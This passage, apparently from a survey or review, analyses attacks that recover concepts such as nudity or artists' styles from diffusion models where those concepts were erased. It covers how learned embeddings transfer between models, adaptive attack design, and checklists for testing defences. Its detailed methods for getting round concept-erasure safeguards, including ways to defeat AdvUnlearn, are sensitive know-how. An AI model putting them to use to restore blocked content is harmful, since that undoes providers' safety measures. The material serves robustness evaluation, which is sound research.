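Most of the stronger attacks require the model's weights, though composing prompts does not. An attacker who can't read the target's weights can still build an attack on a public model and try it on the target. Researchers say an attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was built on.

Transfer between erasure methods means, for example, using a word learned on an ESD model to attack a UCE model. This helps an attacker who knows that a provider has erased churches but not how, because anyone can run the published erasure scripts and practise on the resulting models. Transfer from an original model to an erased one is even more convenient, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a free download. Transfer from an erased model to the original doesn't help an attacker, who could simply prompt the original for a church, but it helps explain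 what the edit did. Transfer between model versions or architectures matters when the provider edited a base model that outsiders can't identify or download.

Rerunning the same search on a new model requires that model's weights, so it doesn't count as transfer. A successful rerun shows that the method works on the new model, but doesn't show whether an old prompt or embedding would.

### How far an ordinary learned word carries

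In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran concept inversion on four erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each learned word on all four. The table shows how often a classifier's top guess for the style was Van Gogh. Prompts with his name produced 0% on every model.

| Word learned on | Tested on UCE | Tested on ESD | Tested on Forget-Me-Not | Tested on Ablating Concepts |
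|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 31% | 3% | 3% | 19% |
| ESD | 34% | 32% | 9% | 81% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1% | 9% | 51% | 60% |
| Ablating Concepts | 26% | 3% | 1% | 44% |

An attack can transfer well from one erased model to another but poorly in the other direction. A word learned on ESD worked on UCE about as well as the word learned on UCE itself, but the UCE word hardly worked on ESD. On Ablating Concepts, the ESD word scored 81%, nearly twice the score of the word learned on that model. Even a search with full access to the target model can therefore miss better embeddings.

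Across the nine concepts Han and colleagues tested, words learned on ESD succeeded on the other three models 58% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for words learned on each of the other methods. ESD may block more of the embeddings near the concept's name, which would push the search towards distant embeddings that the other edits also fail to block.

### Training a word to survive erasure

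Learning a word on the original model mostly fails to produce one that transfers. Han and colleagues think this is because the search settles near the concept's name, where most edits are aimed. Their attack pushes the search away by repeatedly erasing whatever it finds:

1. Start with the original model, some pictures of the concept and an embedding $v$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust $v$, as in concept inversion. Save the result.
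3. Every few rounds, hold $v$ fixed and change the weights until the model treats "a photo of" followed by $v$ like plain "a photo of".
4. Return to step 2 with the altered model, where the old embedding no longer works as well.

The underlying problem is a contest between the embedding and the weights:

$$\min_v \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_v, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

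Here $c_v$ is the encoded caption containing $v$. The embedding tries to lower the denoising error on pictures of the concept, and the weights try to raise it. Raising the error directly would ruin the model, so Han and colleagues use the triangle inequality. For any other noise prediction $\tilde\epsilon$,

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_v, t)\rVert_2 \ge \lVert \epsilon - \tilde\epsilon\rVert_2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_v, t) - \tilde\epsilon\rVert_2$$

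Bringing the model's prediction closer to $\tilde\epsilon$ therefore raises a lower bound on the error. They take $\tilde\epsilon$ to be the prediction for the neutral caption $c_0$, "a photo of", which gives the erasing step

$$\min_\theta \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_v, t) - \operatorname{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_0, t)]\rVert_2^2$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ marks the neutral prediction as a constant, so the update changes the response to $v$ and not the target. A trained denoiser predicts noise fairly well even from a neutral caption, so $\lVert \epsilon - \tilde\epsilon\rVert_2$ is small and the bound guarantees little. But the step imitates erasure reasonably well, and it resembles Ablating Concepts without requiring a choice of anchor.

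The next table averages the results over the nine concepts: dogs, English springers, cars, jeeps, the styles of Van Gogh and Marc Chagall, nudity, Barack Obama and Emma Watson.

| Target | No attack | Words learned on the other erased models | Word learned on the target | Word from repeated erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.4% | 40.1% | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| ESD | 5.7% | 39.2% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
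| Forget-Me-Not | 33.8% | 47.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 10.7% | 60.2% | 74.3% | 73.2% |

The attack did about as well without the target's weights as concept inversion did with full access to them. It was weakest on narrow categories. On ESD, it recovered English springers, a breed of dog, in only 13% of pictures, compared with 98% for dogs in general.

The comparison with ordinary concept inversion may be unfair. The search saves a series of embeddings, and an attacker has to try them on the target to find one that works. If the researchers chose the best one by its score on the targets, their attack had more chances than ordinary concept inversion. They also tested no erasure method that trains against attacks, such as AdvUnlearn or STEREO. Although they call the setting black-box, the target still has to accept an embedding as input.

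Even so, an embedding that works on four differently edited models is good evidence that the edits left some of the same structure in place. All four models started from the same weights, and some of the edits changed only the cross-attention layers. Han and colleagues go further and propose that transferable embeddings lie in "low-density regions" far from the concept's name. They support this with a scatter plot in which embeddings from different models form separate clusters, which fits the proposal but doesn't measure density.

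### From the erased model back to the original

Pham and colleagues put words learned on erased models into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the words still evoked the erased concept. They inferred that erasure had only remapped the concept to other embeddings.

The embedding that recovers Van Gogh's style from the erased model also produces it in the original model, so the two were probably linked before the erasure. If the edit had literally remapped the style to a new embedding, that embedding should mean nothing special in the original model, which never received the edit. Many embeddings produce the style in the original model, and the edit seems to have disabled the ones near his name and left others working.

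This account also explains why words transfer more easily from the erased model to the original than the other way around. If the embeddings that work after erasure mostly worked before it too, a word learned on the erased model should usually work on the original, but erasure may have blocked a word learned on the original. In Weng and colleagues' test on everyday objects, words learned on the original model succeeded on ESD less than half as often as words learned on ESD itself.

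Pham and colleagues demonstrate the transfer only for Van Gogh's style. Han and colleagues provide broader evidence, because their search learns its words partly on a model with simulated erasure. In the original model, these words produced Brad Pitt in 98% of pictures, Chagall's style in 89% and Monet's in 50%. The Monet result also gives a fairer baseline for the erased models, since the same attack recovered Monet's style from ESD in 9% of cases but reached only 50% without erasure.

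Only an erased model's own images can show how much it has kept. None of this measures that, because the original model could always generate images in Van Gogh's style.

### Prompts on other versions of Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues, who developed UnlearnDiffAtk, built nudity prompts against an ESD model based on version 1.4 and tried them on six other models.

| Model tested | P4D prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk prompts |
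|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unerased | 84.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, unerased | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unerased | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not on 1.4 | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Forget-Me-Not on 2.0 | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not on 2.1 | 47.2% | 49.3% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the rates for the plain prompts, even though they look like substantial transfer. For Forget-Me-Not on version 1.4, Kolton and colleagues report a rate of 88.0% for plain prompts with no attack, which is higher than the rate for the transferred prompts.

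The two halves of the table also seem to use different sets of prompts. The percentages for the unerased models match fractions of 113, the number of prompts that ESD had blocked, while those for Forget-Me-Not match fractions of the full 142. Comparing an unerased model with its erased version would therefore be misleading.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop on version 2.0 to its filtered training data. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, which could change what the added tokens do, and the test doesn't separate the two possible causes.

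Han and colleagues' tests show more clearly how UnlearnDiffAtk prompts transfer between erasure methods. Prompts built against ESD produced dogs in 57% of pictures on ESD, 62% on Ablating Concepts and 37% on UCE, where the plain prompts gave 0%. The prompts for Van Gogh's style failed on every model tested, including ESD. Zhang and colleagues had reached 32% on ESD for that style, so the failure may reflect a weak run of the attack. It doesn't show whether a successful prompt would have transferred.

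### What ReLAPSe transfers

Kolton and colleagues say the strategies ReLAPSe learns are transferable across erased models. However, their results tables include no test in which prompts from a language model trained against one erased model are tried on another.

The method's success varies when it is trained against new erasure methods. On AdvUnlearn, ReLAPSe-M, the shared version, recovered churches in 100% of cases and parachutes in 98%. On EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, ReLAPSe-M recovered nudity in 0% of cases and ReLAPSe-S in 19.0%. Testing transfer directly would take little work, since it only requires running the finished prompts on each of the other models.

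### Erased Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 models

A word embedding learned for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't be used in Flux's T5 encoder because it has 768 dimensions and T5's embeddings have 4,096. Text prompts can be reused, but Ring-A-Bell's had little effect on Flux. Jiang and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiffAtk from scratch on Flux.1 [dev], along with Reason2Attack, which uses a language model's reasoning to generate new prompts. The table gives their results for nudity. ConceptPrune erases a concept by disabling neurons associated with it.

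| Model | No attack | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk, run on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux | 44.0% | 67.9% | 100% |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1% | 73.4% | 85.3% |
| ESD, guidance 1 | 21.1% | 59.6% | 76.1% |
| EraseAnything | 29.4% | 71.6% | 82.6% |
| MACE | 30.3% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1% | 40.4% | 64.2% |

UnlearnDiffAtk takes more than 20 minutes per prompt, but it recovered nudity from most of the erased Flux models more than three-quarters of the time. On ten everyday concepts such as cars, it raised the recovery rate on EraseAnything from 25.4% to 92.8%. These results don't fit the claim by Jiang and colleagues that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on Flux, though Ring-A-Bell's results do. UnlearnDiffAtk did much worse on Van Gogh's style, which was the top guess for only 2% of its pictures on ESD and among the top three for 24%. Without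 a score for the original Flux, we can't tell how much of that low rate is due to erasure.

Jiang and colleagues' own attack, ReFlux, changes the model. In Flux, text tokens and image regions share the same attention layers, and the erasure methods reduce the attention that the image pays to the concept's tokens. ReFlux trains a small add-on of 3.57 MB to increase it again, with penalties that keep attention from growing out of control. Another part of its loss trains the model towards

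$$v_\theta(x_t,t) + \eta\left[v_\theta(x_t,c,t) - v_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

where $v_\theta$ is Flux's velocity prediction, $c$ is the erased concept and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. This is ESD's target with the sign flipped back, so it amplifies whatever response to the concept remains. After 200 training steps, the same add-on works for any prompt about that concept.

ReFlux recovered nudity in 86.2% of cases on ESD and 89.0% on EraseAnything. ReFlux is less useful as evidence that the concept survived erasure, because it changes the model's weights.

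The evidence on Stable Diffusion 3 is thinner. Jiang and colleagues include it only in supplementary tests, and their main comparisons all use Flux.

Xiang and colleagues have since tested TINA+ on a version of PixArt with parachutes erased. Ordinary prompts produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 target pictures (84%). The search used the erased model's own weights, so the result shows that the weakness recurs in a different architecture but leaves untested whether a seed from Stable Diffusion would work there.

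### When an attack fails to transfer

An attack may fail on a second erased model only because it is specific to the model it was learned on, so the second model may still be vulnerable to other attacks. In Han and colleagues' tests, a word for jeeps learned on Forget-Me-Not produced no jeeps on UCE. A word learned on UCE itself produced jeeps in 99% of pictures, as did the word from repeated erasure.

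Changing the text encoder can cause the same mistake, as when Ring-A-Bell failed against EraseAnything on Flux and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded.

Before treating a failed transfer as evidence that a model resists attack, a tester should confirm that the attack works on its source model and then run the search again on the target. Even a new search can fail where an attack using another kind of input succeeds. On a model from which STEREO had erased churches, Xiang and colleagues measured success rates of 8% with P4D and 10% with UnlearnDiffAtk, but 78% with TINA+, which starts from pictures of churches.

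## Adapting the attack to the defence

Researchers studying image classifiers dealt with failed searches for adversarial examples years before anyone erased a concept from a diffusion model. These examples are pictures with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them, and researchers usually find them by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference whose developers claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues used other search methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

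A defence that stops a fixed attack may therefore have disrupted only that attack's search. An adaptive attack is a better test, because the attacker designs it after the defence is complete and knows how the defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those attacks were tuned against earlier defences. Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, although the developers of nearly all of them had already run adaptive tests. A common fault in those tests was reusing, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

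### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a broken search. Each has a rough counterpart for erased models.

| Sign in an image classifier | Counterpart in an erased model |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More search steps lower the success rate |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Reworded prompts or a transferred word beat a gradient search on the model itself |
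| An attack with no limit on its changes stays below 100% | The attack does poorly on the original model |
| Random sampling succeeds where the gradient search fails | Random words, or the plain prompt, succeed where the search fails |
| A looser limit on the changes doesn't help | More tokens or more freedom in the embeddings don't help |

The third sign applies only partly here. An attacker with no limit on changes to a picture can replace it, so the attack should succeed against any classifier. But a prompt attack should fail if an edit has truly removed the concept from the model. The original model still has the concept, though, so an attack that does poorly on the original isn't working properly.

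A search can also succeed in lowering its loss without finding a prompt that works. Tramèr and colleagues found that many tests optimised a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, found signs of this in UnlearnDiffAtk. They plotted its loss for two successful and two failed attacks, and it fell in all four. Their explanation is that the search uses noised copies of a target picture, and late in denoising the model relies mostly on that picture, which is absent when the attacker finally runs the prompt. Four runs are few, but they show that a falling loss is not enough to establish that the search is working.

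### How erasure papers usually test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, follow common practice. They propose ReCARE, which erases a concept while protecting harmless things that often appear with it, such as the stars in Van Gogh's paintings. Their appendix gives these attack settings:

| Attack | Settings |
|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 95 nudity prompts with five added tokens, or 50 style or object prompts with three; 50 timesteps and 40 iterations |
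| Ring-A-Bell | The same 95 nudity prompts, at one concept strength (3) and one length (75 tokens), with one picture each |
| Concept inversion | A new word for each model, learned from 6 pictures for a style or 30 for an object, then 500 test pictures |

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the same default settings for every erasure method. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which introduces S-GRACE, also uses default lengths and strengths. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) erase nudity, celebrities, styles and characters, but run their two attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion, only on nudity.

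Kim and colleagues' nudity results show two of the warning signs. On the original model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 39.5% of the time, barely more than the plain prompts (35.2%) and well below concept inversion (56.8%). On AdvUnlearn, the plain prompts succeeded 23.6% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk only 1.2%. An attacker can always send the plain prompt, so an attack should never succeed less often than the plain prompt does. The samples differ (440 pictures for the plain prompts and apparently 81 for UnlearnDiffAtk), but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

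Other groups' results for the same attack on ESD show how much the test matters:

| Nudity test on ESD | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 20.4% | 76.1% |
| *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | 14.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatthee and colleagues | 26% | 92% |
| Meng and colleagues | 42.8% | 100% |

Some of this spread comes from the detectors, since Kim and colleagues count four body-part labels above 0.75, while the S-GRACE tests count any exposed part above 0.45. Some also comes from the erased models, since Meng and colleagues' version of ESD had hardly erased anything (their original model scored 49.1% without an attack). Anyone who saw only the 3.7% would wrongly conclude that ESD resists UnlearnDiffAtk, when it is one of the easier methods to break.

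An adaptive tester would change several settings in Kim and colleagues' appendix. The Ring-A-Bell length of 77 tokens is a poor choice for nudity, because 16 tokens worked better in the Ring-A-Bell paper's tests on ESD. For UnlearnDiffAtk, the tester would try other numbers and positions of tokens, restart from other target pictures, and continue past 40 iterations until the success rate levelled off.

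AdvUnlearn calls for a larger change, because it edits only the text encoder. A tester could compute Ring-A-Bell's target $\tilde e$ with the original encoder, then look for tokens that the edited encoder $f_{\text{edited}}$ maps close to it:

$$\hat P = \arg\min_{P'} \lVert f_{\text{edited}}(P') - \tilde e\rVert_2^2$$

The denoiser hasn't changed, so it should still respond to that target. An attacker who can feed vectors straight into the denoiser could skip the edited encoder and encode the prompt with the public copy of CLIP, which is even simpler. The appendix includes neither test.

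### Erasure methods that train against attacks

Several erasure methods run attacks of their own and erase what they find. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes them as repeating two stages:

$$\min_{v}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(v;\theta) \qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta;v)$$

The first stage holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for an embedding $v$ that recovers the erased concept, usually by minimising the same denoising error that concept inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk minimise. The second stage changes the weights so that $v$ no longer works.

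| Method | Attack during erasure | What it edits | Embeddings used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising error, with fresh noise at each step | Text encoder | 800 | 19.5 hours |
| Receler | Denoising error | Adapters in the denoiser | 500 | 1.5 hours |
| STEREO | Concept inversion, repeated after partial erasures | Denoiser | Not counted | 40 minutes |
| S-GRACE | Denoising error on one noise sample, plus a pull towards the concept's name | Text encoder | 32 | 4 minutes |
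| RECE | Embeddings that can still regenerate the concept, found between closed-form edits | Cross-attention | 3 | Under a minute |

Tramèr and colleagues found that training against a weak attack gives little protection from a stronger one. In the S-GRACE experiments, attacks that used less compute were weaker. On partly erased ESD models, embeddings found with 100 noise samples produced pictures whose average CLIP similarity to the concept was 26.2. This fell to 25.0 with 10 samples and 23.8 with one.

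S-GRACE tries to make up for using a single sample by adding a second term to the attack loss:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left[1-\operatorname{sim}\big(f(v),f(v_{\text{name}})\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the original text encoder, $v_{\text{name}}$ is the embedding of the concept's name, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. With this term, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity fell from 73.9% to 12.7%. The approach works only if the first stage finds the concept, which it never did reliably for violence or illegal activity. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 37.6% of cases for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity.

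The next table gives the same paper's nudity results. Its authors ran some of the tests themselves and copied other figures from earlier papers.

| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 16.9% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 57.8% |
| Receler | 26.8% | 1.1% | 31.2% | 42.3% | Not tested |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 7.8% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 5.6% |
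| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 59.9% |
| RECE | 15.5% | 13.4% | 64.8% | 65.5% | Not tested |

AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do fairly well against prompt searches that use the kind of loss they trained on, but concept inversion breaks each of them more than half the time. The S-GRACE paper attributes this to concept inversion using many more noise samples. The added pull may also contribute, since it keeps the training embeddings near the concept's name, while concept inversion tends to find embeddings far from it.

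The gap is wider for objects and styles. In Kim and colleagues' tests against AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered tench in 2% of cases, while concept inversion recovered it in 95.2%. For Van Gogh's style, the rates were 4% and 57%. Changing how an attack searches for words can have a similar effect, as ReLAPSe's success against AdvUnlearn showed. Receler is weaker than its scores in the table suggest, since BEAP's rewordings and learned words each got past it more than half the time.

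STEREO, which trained against concept inversion, shows the reverse pattern, with attack success rates of 5.6% for concept inversion and 31.0% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Free embeddings include those of real tokens, so the gap probably arises because concept inversion learns one word for all the prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk searches for five new tokens for each prompt. An adaptive tester would therefore learn five free embeddings per prompt. Attacks that start from latents instead of text recover concepts from STEREO and RECE much more often.

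The exact rates for STEREO are still unsettled. In nudity tests by four groups, they range from 4% to 20% for concept inversion and from 0% to 31% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Search budgets and combined attacks

Some papers treat a slow attack as a sign of a good defence. Chatthee and colleagues, for example, report average attack times alongside success rates. UnlearnDiffAtk took 7.1 minutes on average against MACE, where it succeeded 92% of the time, and 14.7 minutes against STEREO, where it succeeded 8% of the time. Failed searches use up the whole budget, so much of the difference in time may just reflect the difference in success. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust, and that testers shouldn't artificially limit an attacker's computing power.

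No single attack is best against every defence, so testers of image classifiers often combine several. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each search has converged. AutoAttack is a useful minimum standard, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because they must be tuned to each defence.

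Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ recovers the concept from prompt $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ prompts, there are two ways to summarise several attacks:

$$\text{best single attack}=\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{a,i} \qquad\qquad \text{best per prompt}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a s_{a,i}$$

The second counts a prompt as broken if any attack breaks it, as a real attacker would. It can never be lower than the first.

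The following numbers are invented. Two erased models, A and B, each face the same 50 church prompts.

| Prompts that produce a church | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, three pictures each | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Concept inversion | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Reworded prompts | 14 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Best single attack | 16 of 50 (32%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
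| Best per prompt | 18 of 50 (36%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

An attacker who tries all three attacks gets a church from model B far more often than from model A, even though B looks safer under each attack alone. This is because the attacks break mostly the same prompts on A and mostly different ones on B. The first row gives the plain prompts as many final pictures as the three attacks together, to check whether generating more pictures would be enough to explain the attacks' success.

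Meng and colleagues tested Dark Miner, their own erasure method, against a combined attack meant to elicit nudity. Dark Miner repeatedly learns an embedding for the concept, checks whether the embedding works and edits the model to remove the concept. They also tested Latent Guard, which blocks prompts with a small classifier on top of the text encoder.

| Method | Concept inversion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Combined |
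|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Miner | 27.7% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| SalUn | 47.6% | 36.0% | 37.0% | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Latent Guard | 63.6% | 68.0% | 99.0% | 36.1% | 42.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 100% | 37.0% | 85.0% | 65.4% | 76.0% |

In three of the four rows, the combined attack did worse than one of its components, which can't happen when both are tested on the same prompts and scored the same way. The combined test used Ring-A-Bell's prompts and different pictures for concept inversion, so its column isn't comparable with the others. A report of a combined attack should give each component's rate on the same prompts.

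### A testing procedure

1. State what the attacker can read, change and feed into the model. Carlini and colleagues hold testers to the developer's own claim. If a developer promised only that typed prompts would fail, an attack through a chosen latent doesn't refute the promise, though it is still worth reporting.
2. Reproduce each attack on the original model and on a weak erasure such as ESD. If the results fall far below the published ones, find out why before testing anything else.
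3. Work out how this defence might obstruct the search, and change the attack to suit. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. If the defence acts during sampling, also search with it switched off, as P4D's developers did.
4. Vary the prompt length, seed noise, target pictures and number of steps. Stop when further effort no longer raises the success rate, and report the whole budget.
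5. Combine attacks that work in different ways, include the plain prompt among them, and take the best result for each prompt.
6. Score the final pictures with a detector that played no part in any search. Give the unattacked prompts as many tries as the attacked ones.
7. Measure the damage to other concepts on the same edited weights, including concepts closely related to the erased one.

The last step matters because attacks also fail on a model that can no longer generate good pictures. In S-GRACE, removing either of two terms that limit the edit's side effects lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 12.7% to zero. But it also raised FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real photographs, from 15 to about 90.

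STEREO's robustness also comes with worse performance on harmless prompts. After erasing nudity, Kim and colleagues prompted each model for portraits of a person and checked whether CLIP ranked "person" above 80 unrelated words. It did so for 97% of the original model's pictures and 11% of STEREO's. Chatthee and colleagues compared pictures of everyday scenes before and after erasure, and found that STEREO changed them far more (139.5 on their scale) than UCE did (4.1).

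Damage scores depend on the detector too. AdvUnlearn scored 36% on the portrait test with CLIP as the detector but 80% with SigLIP, a similar network. The 80% was the highest score of any model, including the original. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that the ranking of methods stayed consistent and that AdvUnlearn remained among the weakest.

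## Checking that an attack recovers knowledge rather than supplying it

A more intensive search for an erased concept may contribute more to the result. Concept inversion fits a new word to 30 pictures of churches, and latent inversion starts from a picture of the concept it is meant to recover. If the erased model then draws a church, it may have kept its knowledge of churches, or the attacker may have supplied that knowledge. This concern is reasonable because Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion to add new subjects to a model's vocabulary.

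Pham and colleagues themselves point out that if textual inversion could produce entirely new concepts, even a model trained on perfectly filtered data might not be safe.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If the model kept the concept | If the attacker supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack on a model that never learned the concept | Does much worse | Works about as well |
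| Same attack on models erased in different ways | Success depends on the edit | Success is similar for every edit |
| New scenes and viewpoints | Details appear that the examples didn't show | Output stays close to the examples |
| Inputs with less room for information | Still work | Stop working |

An attack can also partly recover knowledge and partly supply it. For example, a model may still be able to draw towers, arches and stonework after erasure, while the attacker's examples supply the way they fit together.

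### How much an input can hold

An attack can't supply more information than its input can hold. Picking one of CLIP's roughly 49,000 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so the three to five tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk adds carry at most 47 to 78 bits, which is far too little to describe a picture.

A learned word for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, or 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An uncompressed 512-by-512-pixel picture takes about 500 times as much space, so the word can't be storing the attacker's examples. But it could store a description of them. A plain-English description of Mario would fit easily in 1.5 kilobytes, and a model that was never trained on pictures of Mario could draw much of what it describes. The learned word could therefore work by combining things the model can already draw.

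A seed latent is large enough to hold a whole picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it has 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture.

### Learned words for unfamiliar concepts

Pham and colleagues ran two controls on textual inversion. In one, they searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images, for pictures of four film characters. They found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales, few pictures of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Words learned on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked much worse for the two rare characters.

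The other control used two small diffusion models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One was trained on all ten digits and the other on every digit except zero. Textual inversion for zero worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

Both results favour recovery, but they consist of sample pictures without success rates. The four characters may also differ in how hard they are to draw, and Spider-Man 2099 dates from a 1992 comic, so the collection could contain older versions of him. The digit models are tiny and have few shapes to combine, while Stable Diffusion has far more visual elements to combine, especially for styles. A learned word for Van Gogh could mean "thick, swirling strokes in blue and yellow", which the model might assemble from other painters' work.

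Lu and colleagues also ran textual inversion, which fits one word to example pictures, on seven full-size erased models, using ten objects and three styles. It did not work on every model, which suggests that fitting one word is not enough to teach a model a concept.

| Erasure method | Erased concept, learned word | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
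| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make pictures of the concept less likely. The attack's success rates vary enormously between models, so the example pictures can't fully explain its success. But the three models that resisted best were also the worst at drawing unrelated things, and a damaged model may be harder to teach. Learning a word for something that nobody erased, such as dogs, would help to show whether a model resisted because it had lost the concept or because it was damaged. If that word also failed on the gradient-ascent model, the 0.6% success rate would be little evidence of what the model had kept.

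### A model trained almost without art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues' *Opt-In Art* (2024) provides the closest thing to a proper control for styles. The team trained a model called Blank Canvas Diffusion on 9.11 million photographs, after filtering out pictures whose captions mentioned art and pictures that CLIP matched to art terms. They trained the denoiser and the image encoder from scratch. They used BERT as the text encoder because it learned from text alone, whereas CLIP might have brought in knowledge of what paintings look like.

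Textual inversion with Van Gogh's paintings failed to produce his style from Blank Canvas Diffusion, though it worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is the best evidence so far that a learned word can't by itself teach a model a style. But the evidence is only a handful of pictures for one painter, and the two models differ in more than their exposure to art. Blank Canvas Diffusion has a different text encoder and was trained on about 1.5% as many images, so learned words might work poorly on it for any subject. Learning a word for an ordinary photographed object would have tested that.

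Stable Diffusion 2.0 can't serve as the same kind of control for nudity, because it still produced nudity despite its filtered training images.

Training-free style transfer also worked less well on a model that had not been trained on art. Ren and colleagues tested StyleAligned, which takes a style from a reference picture without changing the model's weights. It scored 0.47 on their measure of style similarity with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with Blank Canvas Diffusion.

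Changing the weights, however, did teach Blank Canvas Diffusion the artists' styles. Ren and colleagues trained small add-ons for the model on 9 to 50 paintings per artist. In a user study, people judged its pictures closer to the artist's style 76.2% of the time when compared with pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from prompts naming the artist.

An attack that fine-tunes an erased model may teach it the concept again rather than recover what it kept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses two such attacks. One is a reversed form of ESD's training, and the other is DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject. If about twenty paintings can teach a style to a model that has hardly seen a painting, then bringing a style back with DreamBooth is poor evidence that the erased model had kept it. How quickly the concept returns could be informative, but only when compared with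 how long a model without the concept takes to learn it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures avoids the objection that the attack supplied the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes a study in which an erased concept reappeared after such training, and the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) cites work in which harmless fine-tuning brought concepts back. If the new pictures contained no trace of the concept, it must have come from the model.

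### Supplying activations instead of pictures

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to restore concepts by adding to the erased model's internal activations. They compared the original model's responses to paired prompts, such as one about a cat and the same one about a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features whose response had weakened after erasure. They then added the original model's values for about 30 of these features to the erased model as it generated images.

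A direction for the erased concept restored it in 40% of pictures, averaged over 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, with the better of two ways to choose the layers. A random direction of matched strength restored it in 2%, and a direction for the wrong concept in 4%. The direction therefore has to represent the erased concept, and disturbing the model is not enough.

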